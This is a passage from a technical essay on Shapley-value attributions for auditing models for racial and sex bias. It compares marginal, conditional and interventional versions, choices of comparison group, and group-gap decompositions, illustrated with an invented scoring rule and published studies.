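Marginal replacement requires only a sample of people, while conditional replacement requires a distribution for each of the $2^d$ sets of features that the auditor might hold fixed. With two yes-or-no features, the auditor can look up the people in the sample who match. With more features, or with features such as exact income, the sample may contain no one who matches.

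In the extreme case, no one else in the data shares any of a person's values. Fixing any one feature then leaves only that person, so the feature fixed first gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, as a result, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model. In their diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the features produced this result. The auditor can count close values as matches, but then the attributions depend on the tolerance. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different attributions, and found no clear basis for choosing between them.

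Aas and colleagues propose four ways to estimate the distributions:

- Assume that the features jointly follow a normal distribution.
- Keep each feature's observed distribution and use a normal distribution only for the dependence between features.
- Use real people as replacements and give more weight to those who resemble the person on the fixed features.
- Weight real people when few features are fixed, and switch to one of the methods based on the normal distribution when many are.

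Weighting real people worked well when the auditor fixed only a few features, but the normal-based methods did better when more were fixed. The combined method switched from weighting to a normal-based method after three features. Watson adds that estimation is especially hard when the data mix different types of variable. Data for racial audits usually do, since race is a category, age is a measurement and prior convictions are a count.

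Software can hide these difficulties. One version of TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, estimates conditional averages from the share of training cases in each branch. Aas and colleagues found that its estimates could be highly inaccurate when features depend on one another. Watson used TreeSHAP for the conditional attributions in his COMPAS audit, where age, criminal record and charge are surely related, so his figures may differ noticeably from the values the formula defines.

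Even with perfect estimates, the auditor would still have to choose which features to include. Kumar and colleagues consider what happens when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose the invented town is completely segregated, so neighbourhood reveals race with certainty, and the auditor adds neighbourhood to the list of features. The scoring rule doesn't change, but whichever of the two comes second now adds nothing, because the auditor already knows it from the first.

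| Conditional attribution | Without neighbourhood | With neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Prior arrest | 2.125 | 1.95 |
| Race | 0.775 | 0.475 |
| Neighbourhood | – | 0.475 |

Race's attribution falls by 39%, although the attributions for race and neighbourhood add up to 0.95, more than race received alone. Two auditors could examine the same rule and defendant and report different figures for race because one auditor's data had an extra column. Under marginal replacement, race's attribution would stay at 0.5 and neighbourhood's would be zero.

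### What the causal version assumes

An interventional attribution requires the auditor to state which features affect which. Auditors rarely have a complete causal diagram, so Watson uses a 2020 method by Heskes and colleagues that needs only a partial ordering. The auditor sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For a credit score, age and sex might come first, then income and savings, then credit history.

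The ordering can determine the result. The 0.9 points for race in the example assumed that race affects arrests and that nothing else affects both. Suppose instead that race has no effect on arrests, and that the two go together only because both depend on where a person's family lived. Making everyone Black would then leave the arrest rate at 40%, and the interventional attributions would be 0.5 for race and 2.4 for the prior arrest, exactly as in the marginal version. Both stories fit the population table, so those data can't show which figure is right. (Some philosophers and social scientists also doubt that it makes sense to treat race as a cause in this way.)

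The interventional attribution also falls short of the total effect of race, even if the causal model is correct. Making everyone Black would raise the average score by 1.3 points, from 4.1 to 5.4, but race receives only 0.9. In the order where the prior arrest comes first, the auditor has already fixed it, so race can no longer act through it. Kumar and colleagues discuss an alternative by Frye and colleagues that drops the symmetry axiom and uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example, that leaves the order "race, then prior arrest", which gives race the full 1.3 points and the prior arrest 1.6. This method can also work with incomplete causal knowledge, but its results are very sensitive to how much the auditor claims to know, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

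### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional replacement a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of a feature's importance. Chen and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, reply that each version is useful for a different purpose. They describe marginal attributions as true to the model and conditional attributions as true to the data, and test each on a task they think suits it.

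"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares marginal and conditional attributions on a logistic regression trained to predict which borrowers would default, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Each applicant's features were ranked by each kind of attribution, and up to ten of them were then set, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were changed in the order of the marginal ranking than in the order of the conditional one.

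This result was close to inevitable. On the log-odds scale they used, logistic regression adds up its terms, so a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature moves to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others. It is possible to change a single entry in a computer this way, but a real applicant who takes a better-paid job may also change their savings and debts.

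Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to use one feature from a group of related ones and leave out the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they spread credit to related genes that the model had left out. This is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who has no special interest in which ones the lasso selected. However, marginal attributions also did better when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among related features. Part of the advantage of conditional attributions therefore came from the type of model.

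The field has not settled on one version since then. Sarpong and Commey, whose taxonomy covers almost nothing published after 2024, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. They match marginal attributions to the question of how the prediction would change if a feature were forced to its reference value, and conditional attributions to the question of how the expected prediction changes when the feature is observed. They also mention a compromise by Frye and colleagues, which restricts the replacements to combinations that could plausibly occur. They do not favor any version, but they endorse Sundararajan and Najmi's advice that researchers say which one they used. Their list of value functions has no separate entry for attributions based on a causal model of the world, which is one reason the word "interventional" still causes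 confusion.

### What a marginal audit leaves out

Watson agrees that each version is "the right answer to a different question". He recommends conditional attributions for some checks of a model's accuracy, where it would be unfair to penalise the model for failing on people who could not exist. He recommends interventional attributions for scientific discovery and planning, since both depend on what would happen if someone changed something in the world. For a model-level audit, he prefers marginal attributions.

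This preference makes sense when the question is whether a formula uses race. A nonzero marginal attribution means the model itself responds to race, so a developer can't dismiss it as a side effect of the correlation between race and arrests. The developer could dismiss a conditional or interventional attribution that way, and might be right. Watson also thinks users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model handles hypothetical cases, including unrealistic ones.

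The cost is that a marginal attribution for race captures only the direct effect of the race input. If race also affects the score by way of arrests, that part appears under "prior arrest". This is why race received more in the interventional version of Watson's COMPAS audit than in the marginal one. The averages for the two groups in the invented population show how much the choice can matter. The gap between Black and white people's average scores is 2.6 points, and each version divides it differently:

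| | Gap through race | Gap through prior arrest | Race's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.0 | 1.6 | 38% |
| Conditional | 1.72 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Interventional | 1.8 | 0.8 | 69% |

An auditor who reports only the race attribution could truthfully say that race accounts for 38% or 69% of the gap, depending on the version used. In the marginal version, the other 1.6 points are in the attributions of other features, so an auditor who compares every feature's attributions by race will find them.

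Whether an auditor can ignore the 1.6 points depends on the standard of fairness. If the standard forbids only the direct use of race, the marginal attribution is the relevant measure. Ferrara uses a stricter standard, in which equal treatment means that a model's internal logic does not depend on group membership "either directly or ...". A model with a marginal race attribution of zero could still fail that standard by treating the groups differently through arrests.

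## With whom should people be compared?

Under marginal replacement, race accounts for 0.5 of the Black defendant's 7 points if the replacement values come from everyone, 1.0 if they come from white people, and nothing if they come from Black people. In all three cases, the rule adds one point for being Black. So an auditor who uses marginal replacement still has to choose the comparison group.

### One defendant, four comparison groups

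The invented rule adds up its terms, so each feature's marginal attribution depends on how far the defendant's value is from the comparison group's average. A comparison group with different averages therefore gives different attributions.

| Comparison group | Average score | Race | Prior arrest | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | Why does this defendant score above the average person? |
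| White people | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | Why above the average white person? |
| Black people | 5.4 | 0 | 1.6 | Why above the average Black person? |
| People with a prior arrest | 6.75 | 0.25 | 0 | Why above the average person with a prior arrest? |

When the defendant is compared with Black people, race gets an attribution of zero even though the rule uses race. Everyone in that group has the same race as the defendant, so race can't explain any difference between the defendant and the group. The prior arrest also gets zero when the defendant is compared with people who all have one. Race gets only a quarter of a point in that comparison because only a quarter of those people are white.

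Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that a marginal attribution is an average over one-to-one comparisons, if each comparison takes all its replacement values from the same person. The defendant's race attribution is 1 in a comparison with any white person and 0 in a comparison with any Black person. The figure of 0.5 is the average over a population that is half white.

They conclude that an attribution explains why a prediction differs from particular other predictions, and that whoever wants the explanation should choose those other predictions deliberately. Their example is a high-income borrower whose loan application a model rejected. The model put the borrower's risk of default at 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted ones. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 in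 the comparison with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively in the comparison with accepted applicants. Someone who looked only at the first comparison would have thought these features did not contribute to the rejection.

Watson gives a sharper case. A loan applicant he calls Ruth has a predicted chance of success of 0.73, just under the bank's cutoff of 0.74, while the average applicant's is 0.70. Attributions against everyone would explain why Ruth did better than average, when she wants to know why she was refused. Watson therefore compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics, and finds that the length of her loan, about twice that group's average, counted against her. (This selects comparators by their predictions, as Watson also did when he compared high-risk defendants with lower-scored ones, and it has the same drawback in a bias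 audit.)

The population average can also be an odd comparison. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no possible case with the average prediction. In the invented population, the average score is 4.1, but everyone scores 2, 3, 6 or 7.

An average over comparisons can also hide large effects that cancel out. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, for a prediction of 210. Yet it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the one-to-one comparisons, and its attribution was positive in some and negative in others. An auditor can guard against this by reporting the spread of race attributions as well as their average.

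An auditor can also match people individually. *FairSHAP* (Bian, 2025) pairs each person with the most similar person in the other racial or sex group who had the same recorded outcome. It uses the pairs to divide up a measure of unfairness, but an auditor could divide up a difference in scores the same way. If the defendant's match is a white person with a prior arrest, race gets an attribution of 1.0 and the prior arrest gets 0. This comparison is only between people with equal records, so it leaves out the fact that Black people in the population are three times as likely to have a record.

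### Dividing the gap between two groups

Marginal attributions split the 2.6-point gap between Black and white people's average scores into 1.0 for race and 1.6 for prior arrests. The choice of comparison group matters less for this split than for a single defendant's attributions. When people are compared with everyone, the average race attribution is 0.5 for Black people and −0.5 for white people. When they are compared with people who have a prior arrest, it is 0.25 and −0.75. The difference is 1.0 in both cases because subtracting the white average from the Black average cancels the comparison group's average. For a rule that adds up its terms, the racial difference in attributions is therefore safer to report than either group's attribution alone.

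This no longer holds if race changes the effect of another feature. Suppose the rule added 6 points for a Black person's prior arrest and still added 4 for a white person's. The average Black score would rise to 6.6 and the gap to 3.8. Black people would still have more arrests, but the auditor would have to decide how many points each extra arrest is worth:

| Points per arrest | Gap through prior arrests | Gap through race | Race's share |
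|---|---|---|---|
| White people's (4) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 58% |
| Black people's (6) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 37% |
| Average of the two (5) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 47% |

Economists and demographers have argued about this choice for decades. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace its history. Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two groups' rates in 1955. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published regression versions for wages in 1973, unaware of her work. Kitagawa's method turns out to be a special case of theirs, for yes-or-no outcomes and characteristics that fall into categories. In the regression version, the gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is

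$$\bar Y_A-\bar Y_B=\underbrace{(\bar X_A-\bar X_B)\,b^*}_{\text{explained}}+\underbrace{\bar X_A(b_A-b^*)+\bar X_B(b^*-b_B)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

where $\bar Y$ is a group's average outcome, $\bar X$ its average characteristics (including a constant), and $b_A$ and $b_B$ the regression coefficients for each group. The analyst has to choose the reference coefficients $b^*$. In the original scoring rule, both groups get 4 points per arrest, so every choice gives 1.6 explained and 1.0 unexplained.

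The choice of reference group greatly changed the result in *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials* (Cotton, 1988), which compared the pay of 21,341 white men and 2,785 Black men in the 1980 US census. The white men earned $7.48 an hour on average and the Black men $6.04. Unequal treatment accounted for 95.4% of the gap in log wages when Cotton valued differences in education, experience and other characteristics at the rates Black men received, but only 48.5% at the rates white men received.

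Cotton thought both references were wrong because discrimination underpays one group and overpays the other, so neither is paid what it would earn in a fair market. Using either group as the reference assumes that its pay would stay the same if discrimination ended. Cotton instead averaged the two sets of coefficients, weighting each by that group's share of working men, about 90% of whom were white. This attributed 49.1% of the gap to skills, 22.5% to white men's advantage and 28.4% to Black men's disadvantage. Because white men's coefficients had about 90% of the weight, the result was bound to be close to the one that used only theirs.

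*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) lists other proposals, including equal weights and coefficients from a single regression on both groups. Koh divides the gap using a method related to the Shapley value that works for any model, and shows that for linear models it reduces to equal weights. The marginal attributions in the altered rule also reduce to equal weights. If the auditor compares every Black person with white people, race receives an average of 1.8 points, as in the table's last row. An auditor who uses Shapley values has therefore taken a position in the economists' dispute, perhaps without knowing it.

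Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, object that averaging can hide a contradiction. They compared men's and women's death rates in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to this gap when women were the reference, but reduced it by 0.7 points when men were, although the reduction was not significantly different from zero. The average, an increase of 0.7 points, would hide the disagreement about the direction of the effect.

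The explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tables of data. Most of these reversals could have been noise, since only 2 of those with linear regression and 19 of those with TabPFN were significant at the 5% level. But Quintero and colleagues prove that reversals can occur even with unlimited data, and they recommend always reporting both references.

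Economists calculate the unexplained part of a wage gap as a residual, and Cotton warns that it includes the effect of anything missing from the data, such as the quality of people's schools. An auditor with access to a model can avoid this problem by switching race in the model, which involves no such hidden factors. But the auditor still can't observe which group's treatment is the fair one. If a rule adds 6 points for a Black person's arrest and 4 for a white person's, running the rule won't show whether 4, 6 or 5 is right.

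Comparing attributions feature by feature can also mislead about the overall gap. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that scores can depend on group even if no single feature's attributions do. This is a reason to predict group membership from all the attributions together, as *Beyond Demographic Parity* did. Scores can also be independent of group even if individual features' attributions are not.

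### Barach's case for a privileged baseline

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) argues for comparing people with the advantaged group instead of the population average. The audit runs the model twice for each candidate, once on the real record and once with sex, race and age group set to the values of the privileged groups and everything else unchanged. The difference between the two scores is the candidate's shift. Barach calls a changed decision a flip, and counts a rejected candidate as harmed if they would have advanced with the privileged groups' values.

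According to Barach, comparing people with a population average could produce a nonzero shift even for a decision that used no protected information. This is wrong for marginal attributions, which are zero for any feature the model ignores, whatever the comparison group.

Barach's better argument is that auditors can use the privileged baseline to answer a clear question: would this decision differ if the model treated the candidate as a member of the advantaged group? This baseline also shows the full effect of race. In the running example, the race attribution is 1.0 for Black people and 0 for white people, instead of 0.5 and −0.5.

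To test the method, Barach trained logistic regressions to stand in for real screening systems. One used the Adult dataset of US census records, with an income above $50,000 counting as selection. The other used ProPublica's COMPAS data, with race as the only protected feature.

The Adult results suggest that deciding who is privileged is harder than it looks. Of all decisions, 8.0% were flips, but only 0.90% involved harmed candidates. The other 7.1% involved people who were selected but would have been rejected at the supposedly privileged baseline. Men's scores were also 7.49 points above their baseline on average, which being male cannot explain because the baseline is also male. The most likely explanation is age. Barach treats people aged 40 and over as disadvantaged because the law protects them from age discrimination, but older workers tend to earn more, so a model that predicts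 income would probably favour them.

Barach then ranked the Adult decisions by the size of the shift and checked how well the ranking identified flips. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging people by group membership and 0.883 for flagging decisions close to the threshold. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership. Finding 80% of the harmed candidates required reviewing 34% of decisions.

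These figures are less impressive than they look, because Barach defines a harmed candidate by the same counterfactual that produces the ranking. The two runs of the model already show whether the decision changes, so an auditor could list every harmed candidate by reviewing 0.90% of decisions, without a ranking. The test also provides no outside evidence, such as a human reviewer's finding, that the flagged candidates suffered discrimination.

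Barach's most useful result is a negative one. US regulators use a four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Barach reversed every flipped decision and recalculated the ratios:

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women to men, Adult | 0.078 | 0.449 |
| Non-white to white people, Adult | 0.386 | 0.582 |
| Black to white people, COMPAS | 0.645 | 0.703 |

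All three improved but stayed below 0.80. Barach's explanation is that features counted as merit, such as education and working hours, are correlated with sex and race. The running example is an extreme case. Race changes nobody's detention decision there, so this audit would flag no one, yet the court would release 40% of Black people and 80% of white people, a ratio of 0.5.

### How many people to compare with

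Software usually draws a sample from the comparison group because using everyone takes too long. The attribution then depends partly on who happens to be in the sample. Since a marginal attribution is an average over one-to-one comparisons, Merrick and Taly could give it an ordinary 95% confidence interval:

$$\bar\phi\pm\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average attribution over $n$ sampled people and $s$ is the standard deviation of the one-to-one attributions. For the Black defendant compared with everyone, $s$ is 0.5 for race. A sample of 100 people gives a margin of about 0.1 either way, and a sample of 10 gives about 0.3, which is large relative to an attribution of 0.5. If the comparison group is entirely white, every comparison gives exactly 1 and there is no sampling error for race.

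Real models can be much noisier. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle model, with 100 recorded hours as reference data, the interval for the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15, which was too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

Samples of 100 remain common, and the problem persists. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained the same models' predictions, using a new sample of 100 each time. The top-ranked features often changed, even for predictions the model made with high confidence. For one rejected loan applicant, two runs had no top-three feature in common. An auditor who runs the software once could therefore report race as a leading factor when a second run would have left it off the list.

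*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that attributions and rankings became more stable as the comparison sample grew, but did not establish a best size. A larger sample also needs proportionally more computation, and it cannot correct for comparing people with the wrong group. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, replacing the sample with a few typical cases also made the results more stable, but those results could differ sharply from the ones based on all the data. The typical cases are in effect a different comparison group.

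### Shopping for a comparison group

An auditor can determine the result by choosing the comparison group. A company that wants to look fair could compare a Black defendant only with other Black defendants and truthfully report a race attribution of zero. An opponent could report 1.0 for the same defendant and the same rule by choosing a different comparison group.

Watson gives three replies to this objection. First, there may be nobody who meets the auditor's criteria, so an auditor can't always find the comparison they want. Second, if only a few people meet them, the estimates will be unstable and should fail a proper statistical test. Third, people will disagree about the right comparison, so auditors should state their choices openly, which makes manipulation harder.

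The first two replies apply only to groups that are empty or very small. In the running example, the auditor can move race's attribution anywhere from 0 to 1.0 using comparison groups that each contain at least 40% of the population. Every one of those attributions would pass a significance test with a large enough sample, because each is correct for the comparison group used.

The third reply is stronger but incomplete, because an auditor can describe the chosen group in full and still hide the search that led to it. Watson's own algorithm runs such a search and keeps whichever candidate group has the highest expected reward for the user. That may suit Ruth, who wants useful advice about her loan, but it is a poor way to gather evidence for a lawsuit.

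Quintero and colleagues suspect that most misuse comes from people who don't know the choice of reference group matters. Several of the published papers they reviewed reported one reference group and gave no reason for leaving out the other. They are less worried about deliberate abuse, because a dishonest analyst can already manipulate the sample, the features or the model.

Before computing any attributions, an auditor should write down the question and the three choices that Watson says define a comparison: which features the comparators must share with the person, how to draw the values of the other features, and which outcomes the comparators must have had. The auditor should also choose the sample size and the number of repeated runs in advance. The report should give the results with each racial group as the reference, and disclose any other comparison the auditor tried.

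For marginal attributions, an auditor can go further and let readers choose the comparison group themselves. By Merrick and Taly's result, the attribution against any group is a weighted average of the attributions against its members. The Black defendant with a prior arrest can be compared with only four kinds of people:

| Compared with | Race | Prior arrest |
|---|---|---|
| White, no prior arrest | 1 | 4 |
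| Black, no prior arrest | 0 | 4 |
| White, prior arrest | 1 | 0 |
| Black, prior arrest | 0 | 0 |

Weighting these rows by their shares of the population (40%, 20%, 10% and 30%) gives 0.5 for race and 2.4 for the prior arrest. Using a different comparison group in this example only changes the weights. Real data would include too many kinds of people for a short table, but an auditor could publish the one-to-one attributions as a data file, without names. A court or a critic could then check whether a different comparison group would change the finding.

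## What if race is not an input to the model?

Most organisations that use predictive models leave race out of them. The marginal attribution for race is then zero for everyone, because changing a value the model does not use cannot change its output. The model can still give racial groups very different scores, so researchers have looked for other ways to use attributions in an audit.

Without the race term, the invented rule gives everyone 2 points and adds 4 for a prior arrest. Black people now average 4.4 points and white people 2.8, so 1.6 points of the original 2.6-point gap remain. The Black defendant with a prior arrest scores 6, compared with a population average of 3.6.

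| | Defendant: race | Defendant: prior arrest | Gap through race | Gap through prior arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the auditor learns race first, the expected score rises from 3.6 to 4.4, because Black people are more likely to have a prior arrest. Learning race after the arrest adds nothing, because the arrest already determines the score. The conditional attribution for race is the average of these two changes, 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4. So race accounts for none of the gap if the auditor asks what the rule uses, and half of it if they ask what they can infer about a person's score from their race.

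### Attributions from observed people only

Mase and colleagues chose a conditional attribution for their COMPAS audit because of this problem. Mase and colleagues object that any method based on changing a model's inputs will automatically clear a model that leaves race out, even if its developer chose the other inputs to stand in for race. Their method, cohort Shapley, instead averages the predictions for real people who match the person being explained:

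$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i\in C_S}\hat y_i$$

where $C_S$ is the set of people who match on the features in $S$, and $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for person $i$. For the race-blind rule, this gives the same 0.4 for race as in the table.

The method needs only one number per person, so it works equally well on outcomes and errors. These are the average race attributions for COMPAS, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending:

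| What the attribution explains | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 0.067 | −0.101 | 0.168 |
| Reoffending | 0.032 | −0.048 | 0.080 |
| False positive | 0.022 | −0.033 | 0.055 |
| False negative | −0.014 | 0.021 | −0.035 |

In the first row, the attribution was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every white one. Race was about twice as informative about a defendant's score as about whether the defendant reoffended. Being Black made a false positive more likely and a false negative less likely.

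This pattern can also arise when a flag means the same risk of reoffending for both groups, so it isn't enough to show that COMPAS overestimates the risk of Black defendants. Suppose that 60% of people with a prior arrest reoffend and 30% of other people do, whatever their race, and that a court flags everyone with a prior arrest. The court flags 60% of Black people, of whom 48% reoffend overall, and 20% of white people, of whom 36% reoffend overall. If the auditor subtracts each person's flag from their outcome and applies cohort Shapley to the result, the attribution to race is −0.07 for Black people and 0.07 for white people, compared with −0.035 and 0.054 for COMPAS. In the invented case, this happens because the threshold turns a 60% risk into a 1 and a 30% risk into a 0.

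The matching is also coarse. Mase and colleagues sorted ages into three bands and prior convictions into five, so a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old count as the same age. If Black defendants tend to be younger within a band, some of the effect of age will be attributed to race.

### Dividing the group gap among the features

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, attribute the group gap itself instead of individual predictions. They label one group $a=0$ and the other $a=1$, and replace each person's prediction with

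$$g_a(x)=f(x)\cdot\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of the population in that person's group. In the invented population, with Black people as group 0, this doubles every Black person's score and multiplies every white person's by −2. The value function is the usual marginal one, applied to $g$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X'}\bigl[g_a(x_S,X'_R)\bigr]$$

Here $X'_R$ stands for replacement values drawn from the population for the features left out. The label $a$ always stays at the person's true group, even if the auditor replaces the race input. Averaging the resulting Shapley values over the whole population gives one number $\Phi_i$ per feature, and these numbers add up to the group gap:

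$$\sum_i\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid a=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid a=1]$$

The result is the same as subtracting one group's average attributions from the other's. Within a group, $g$ is $f$ times a constant, so by linearity its attributions are those of $f$ times the same constant, and $p(a)$ cancels when the auditor averages over the population. Under the race-blind rule, prior arrests have an average attribution of 0.8 for Black people and −0.8 for white people, so $\Phi$ is 1.6 for prior arrests and 0 for race. The new value function is still useful because an auditor can adapt it to other standards of fairness, for instance by averaging only over people with the same outcome.

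Begley and colleagues used the method to show that a model can still treat men and women differently when sex has an attribution of zero. They trained a small neural network on the Adult census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, with sex as an input. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in the output when they switched a person's sex. The retrained network no longer responded to sex, and sex got an attribution of zero. But it made the same prediction as the original in more than 98% of test cases, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attributions for marital status and relationship rose instead. The relationship column lists some people as "husband" or "wife", which reveals their sex.

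They also trained a second network to correct the first one's predictions until the gap almost disappeared. In the corrected model, marital status and some other features still pushed men's and women's predictions apart, but sex and relationship pushed them back together. The model that did not use sex, by contrast, kept 95% of the gap.

Begley and colleagues argue that a developer cannot hide unfairness from their method, because the attributions must add up to the gap. This is true of the total, but an auditor can calculate the total without attributions by subtracting one average from the other. The attributions add only a breakdown of the gap by feature, and the retraining did change that breakdown.

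### Misreported inputs and misreported outcomes

Attributing 1.6 points to prior arrests shows that the gap enters the rule through that input, but not why the groups' arrest records differ. In 2020, Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, also proposed comparing groups' average attributions. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tries this on simulated credit data in which the cause of every gap is known. Half of the 10,000 simulated borrowers are women. The model's only inputs are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Whether borrowers default depends on four hidden traits, such as income stability and spending restraint, which are unrelated to sex, so any gap between men and women must come from an error.

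| Error in the data | Effect on women's predicted risk | Features responsible for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Records understate women's income | Higher | Reported income |
| Records omit some of women's late payments | Lower | Late payments |
| Records omit some of women's defaults | None | None |
| The same, and the model also sees a shopping score correlated with sex | Lower | Shopping score |
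| The same, and records also understate women's job history | None overall | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

When the records omitted some of women's defaults, the labels were wrong but no gap appeared, because none of the four features indicated who was a woman. Adding a score for purchases from "brand X" let the model learn the error. The feature attributions then assigned the gap to the shopping score, although it was recorded correctly for everyone and had nothing to do with defaults.

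An auditor who sees a large attribution for the shopping score can't tell whether the score or the labels are at fault. Lundberg solves this by adding sex to a test copy of the model. In the simulation, the part of the gap attributed to the shopping score moved to sex, while the part attributed to job history did not move. He concluded that the first part came from the labels and the second from a misreported feature. An auditor of a race-blind model could likewise add race to a test copy.

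That conclusion depends on knowing that women and men default equally often. If women defaulted less for reasons that the other features did not capture, the attribution to sex would reflect that difference just as it reflected the error. SHAP acknowledges the same limit for income, where the attributions are the same whether women earn less or the records understate their income.

### Predicting group membership from the attributions

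In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Carlos Mougan and colleagues raise a different objection, that Lundberg's method compares averages, and two groups can have equal averages but receive different scores. Their counterexample has two features, each equal to 0 or 1 with even odds, and a score equal to the first feature minus the second. The first group is everyone whose two values match, and the second is everyone whose values differ. Everyone in the first group scores 0, while half of the second group scores 1 and the other half scores −1. Both groups average 0, and each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both, so the comparison shows no difference. But if a bank approves everyone who scores 1, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first.

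The objection shows that Lundberg's method can't establish that scores are independent of group, but not that the method divides the average gap wrongly. In the counterexample, the average gap and each feature's share of it are zero.

Mougan and colleagues' own test checks a stricter standard, which they call equal treatment. Under this standard, the attributions, taken together, should be independent of group membership. The auditor splits the data into three parts and trains the model on the first. The auditor then trains a second model, the "inspector", to predict race from the model's attributions on the second part, and measures the inspector's AUC on attributions from the third.

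The first test used simulated data with three features, one of which was correlated with group membership. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when the outcome depended on that feature, and stayed close to 0.5 when the outcome did not. An inspector trained on the features themselves raised a false alarm in the second case, because it could predict group membership from information that the model barely used. An advantage of attributions over the raw data is that they can show whether a model relies on a proxy, not merely whether the data contain one.

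They then trained models on four tasks from US census data and compared the racial groups in pairs. For white and Black people, an inspector could predict race better from the attributions than from the model's predictions in all four:

| What the model predicts | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Employment | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 0.599 | 0.569 |
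| Same address a year earlier | 0.611 | 0.518 |

An auditor who looked only at the predictions in the last row might have concluded that the model treated the two groups almost identically. A separate test on the income task gave an AUC of 0.620 for white and Black people (95% confidence interval 0.612 to 0.627), compared with 0.501 for groups assigned at random. Education was an important source of the differences in that task.

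The AUC is hard to interpret as a measure of how much bias there is. Under the race-blind rule, an inspector given the arrest attributions has an AUC of 0.70. The AUC would still be 0.70 if the rule added 0.04 points for a prior arrest instead of 4, although the gap would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.016. Any model that uses a feature whose distribution differs by race is likely to fail the test, however little the feature affects anyone's score.

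The AUC also depends on the inspector. For one type of model, Mougan and colleagues got values from 0.634 to 0.821 by changing only the type of inspector. In their main experiments, they used logistic regression as the inspector. It would have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on their counterexample, because it adds up the effects of the two attributions and cannot detect whether they match. An AUC near 0.5 may therefore mean only that the inspector was too simple.

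In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), who worked at the US lender Discover Financial Services, also measure bias in points. They compare whole distributions of scores because lenders often choose the cutoff only after building the model. They measure bias as the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores, split it into the parts that favour each group, and use the Shapley formula to divide it among the features. For the race-blind rule, the distance is 1.6 points, all of which disadvantages Black people and is attributed to prior arrests. In the counterexample, the distance is 1, and each feature gets half because neither separates the groups alone.

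### Inferring race from names and addresses

All of these methods require the auditor to know each person's race, even though race is not an input to the model. US lenders usually don't record race. According to Miroshnikov and colleagues, US lending law rules out methods that use an applicant's race to train or run a model, but a lender's compliance staff may use estimates of race to check the results.

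The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. The surname gives even odds, and the address multiplies them by three, so someone with that surname and address has a 75% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. A later version adds first names.

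The auditor can assign each person to their most likely race, or count a person with a 75% chance as three quarters Black and one quarter white. Either choice can distort the gap, in ways that depend on why the groups' records differ. Suppose the method gives half of the invented population an 80% chance of being Black and the other half a 20% chance, and that these figures are accurate. The race-blind rule would then produce the following gaps:

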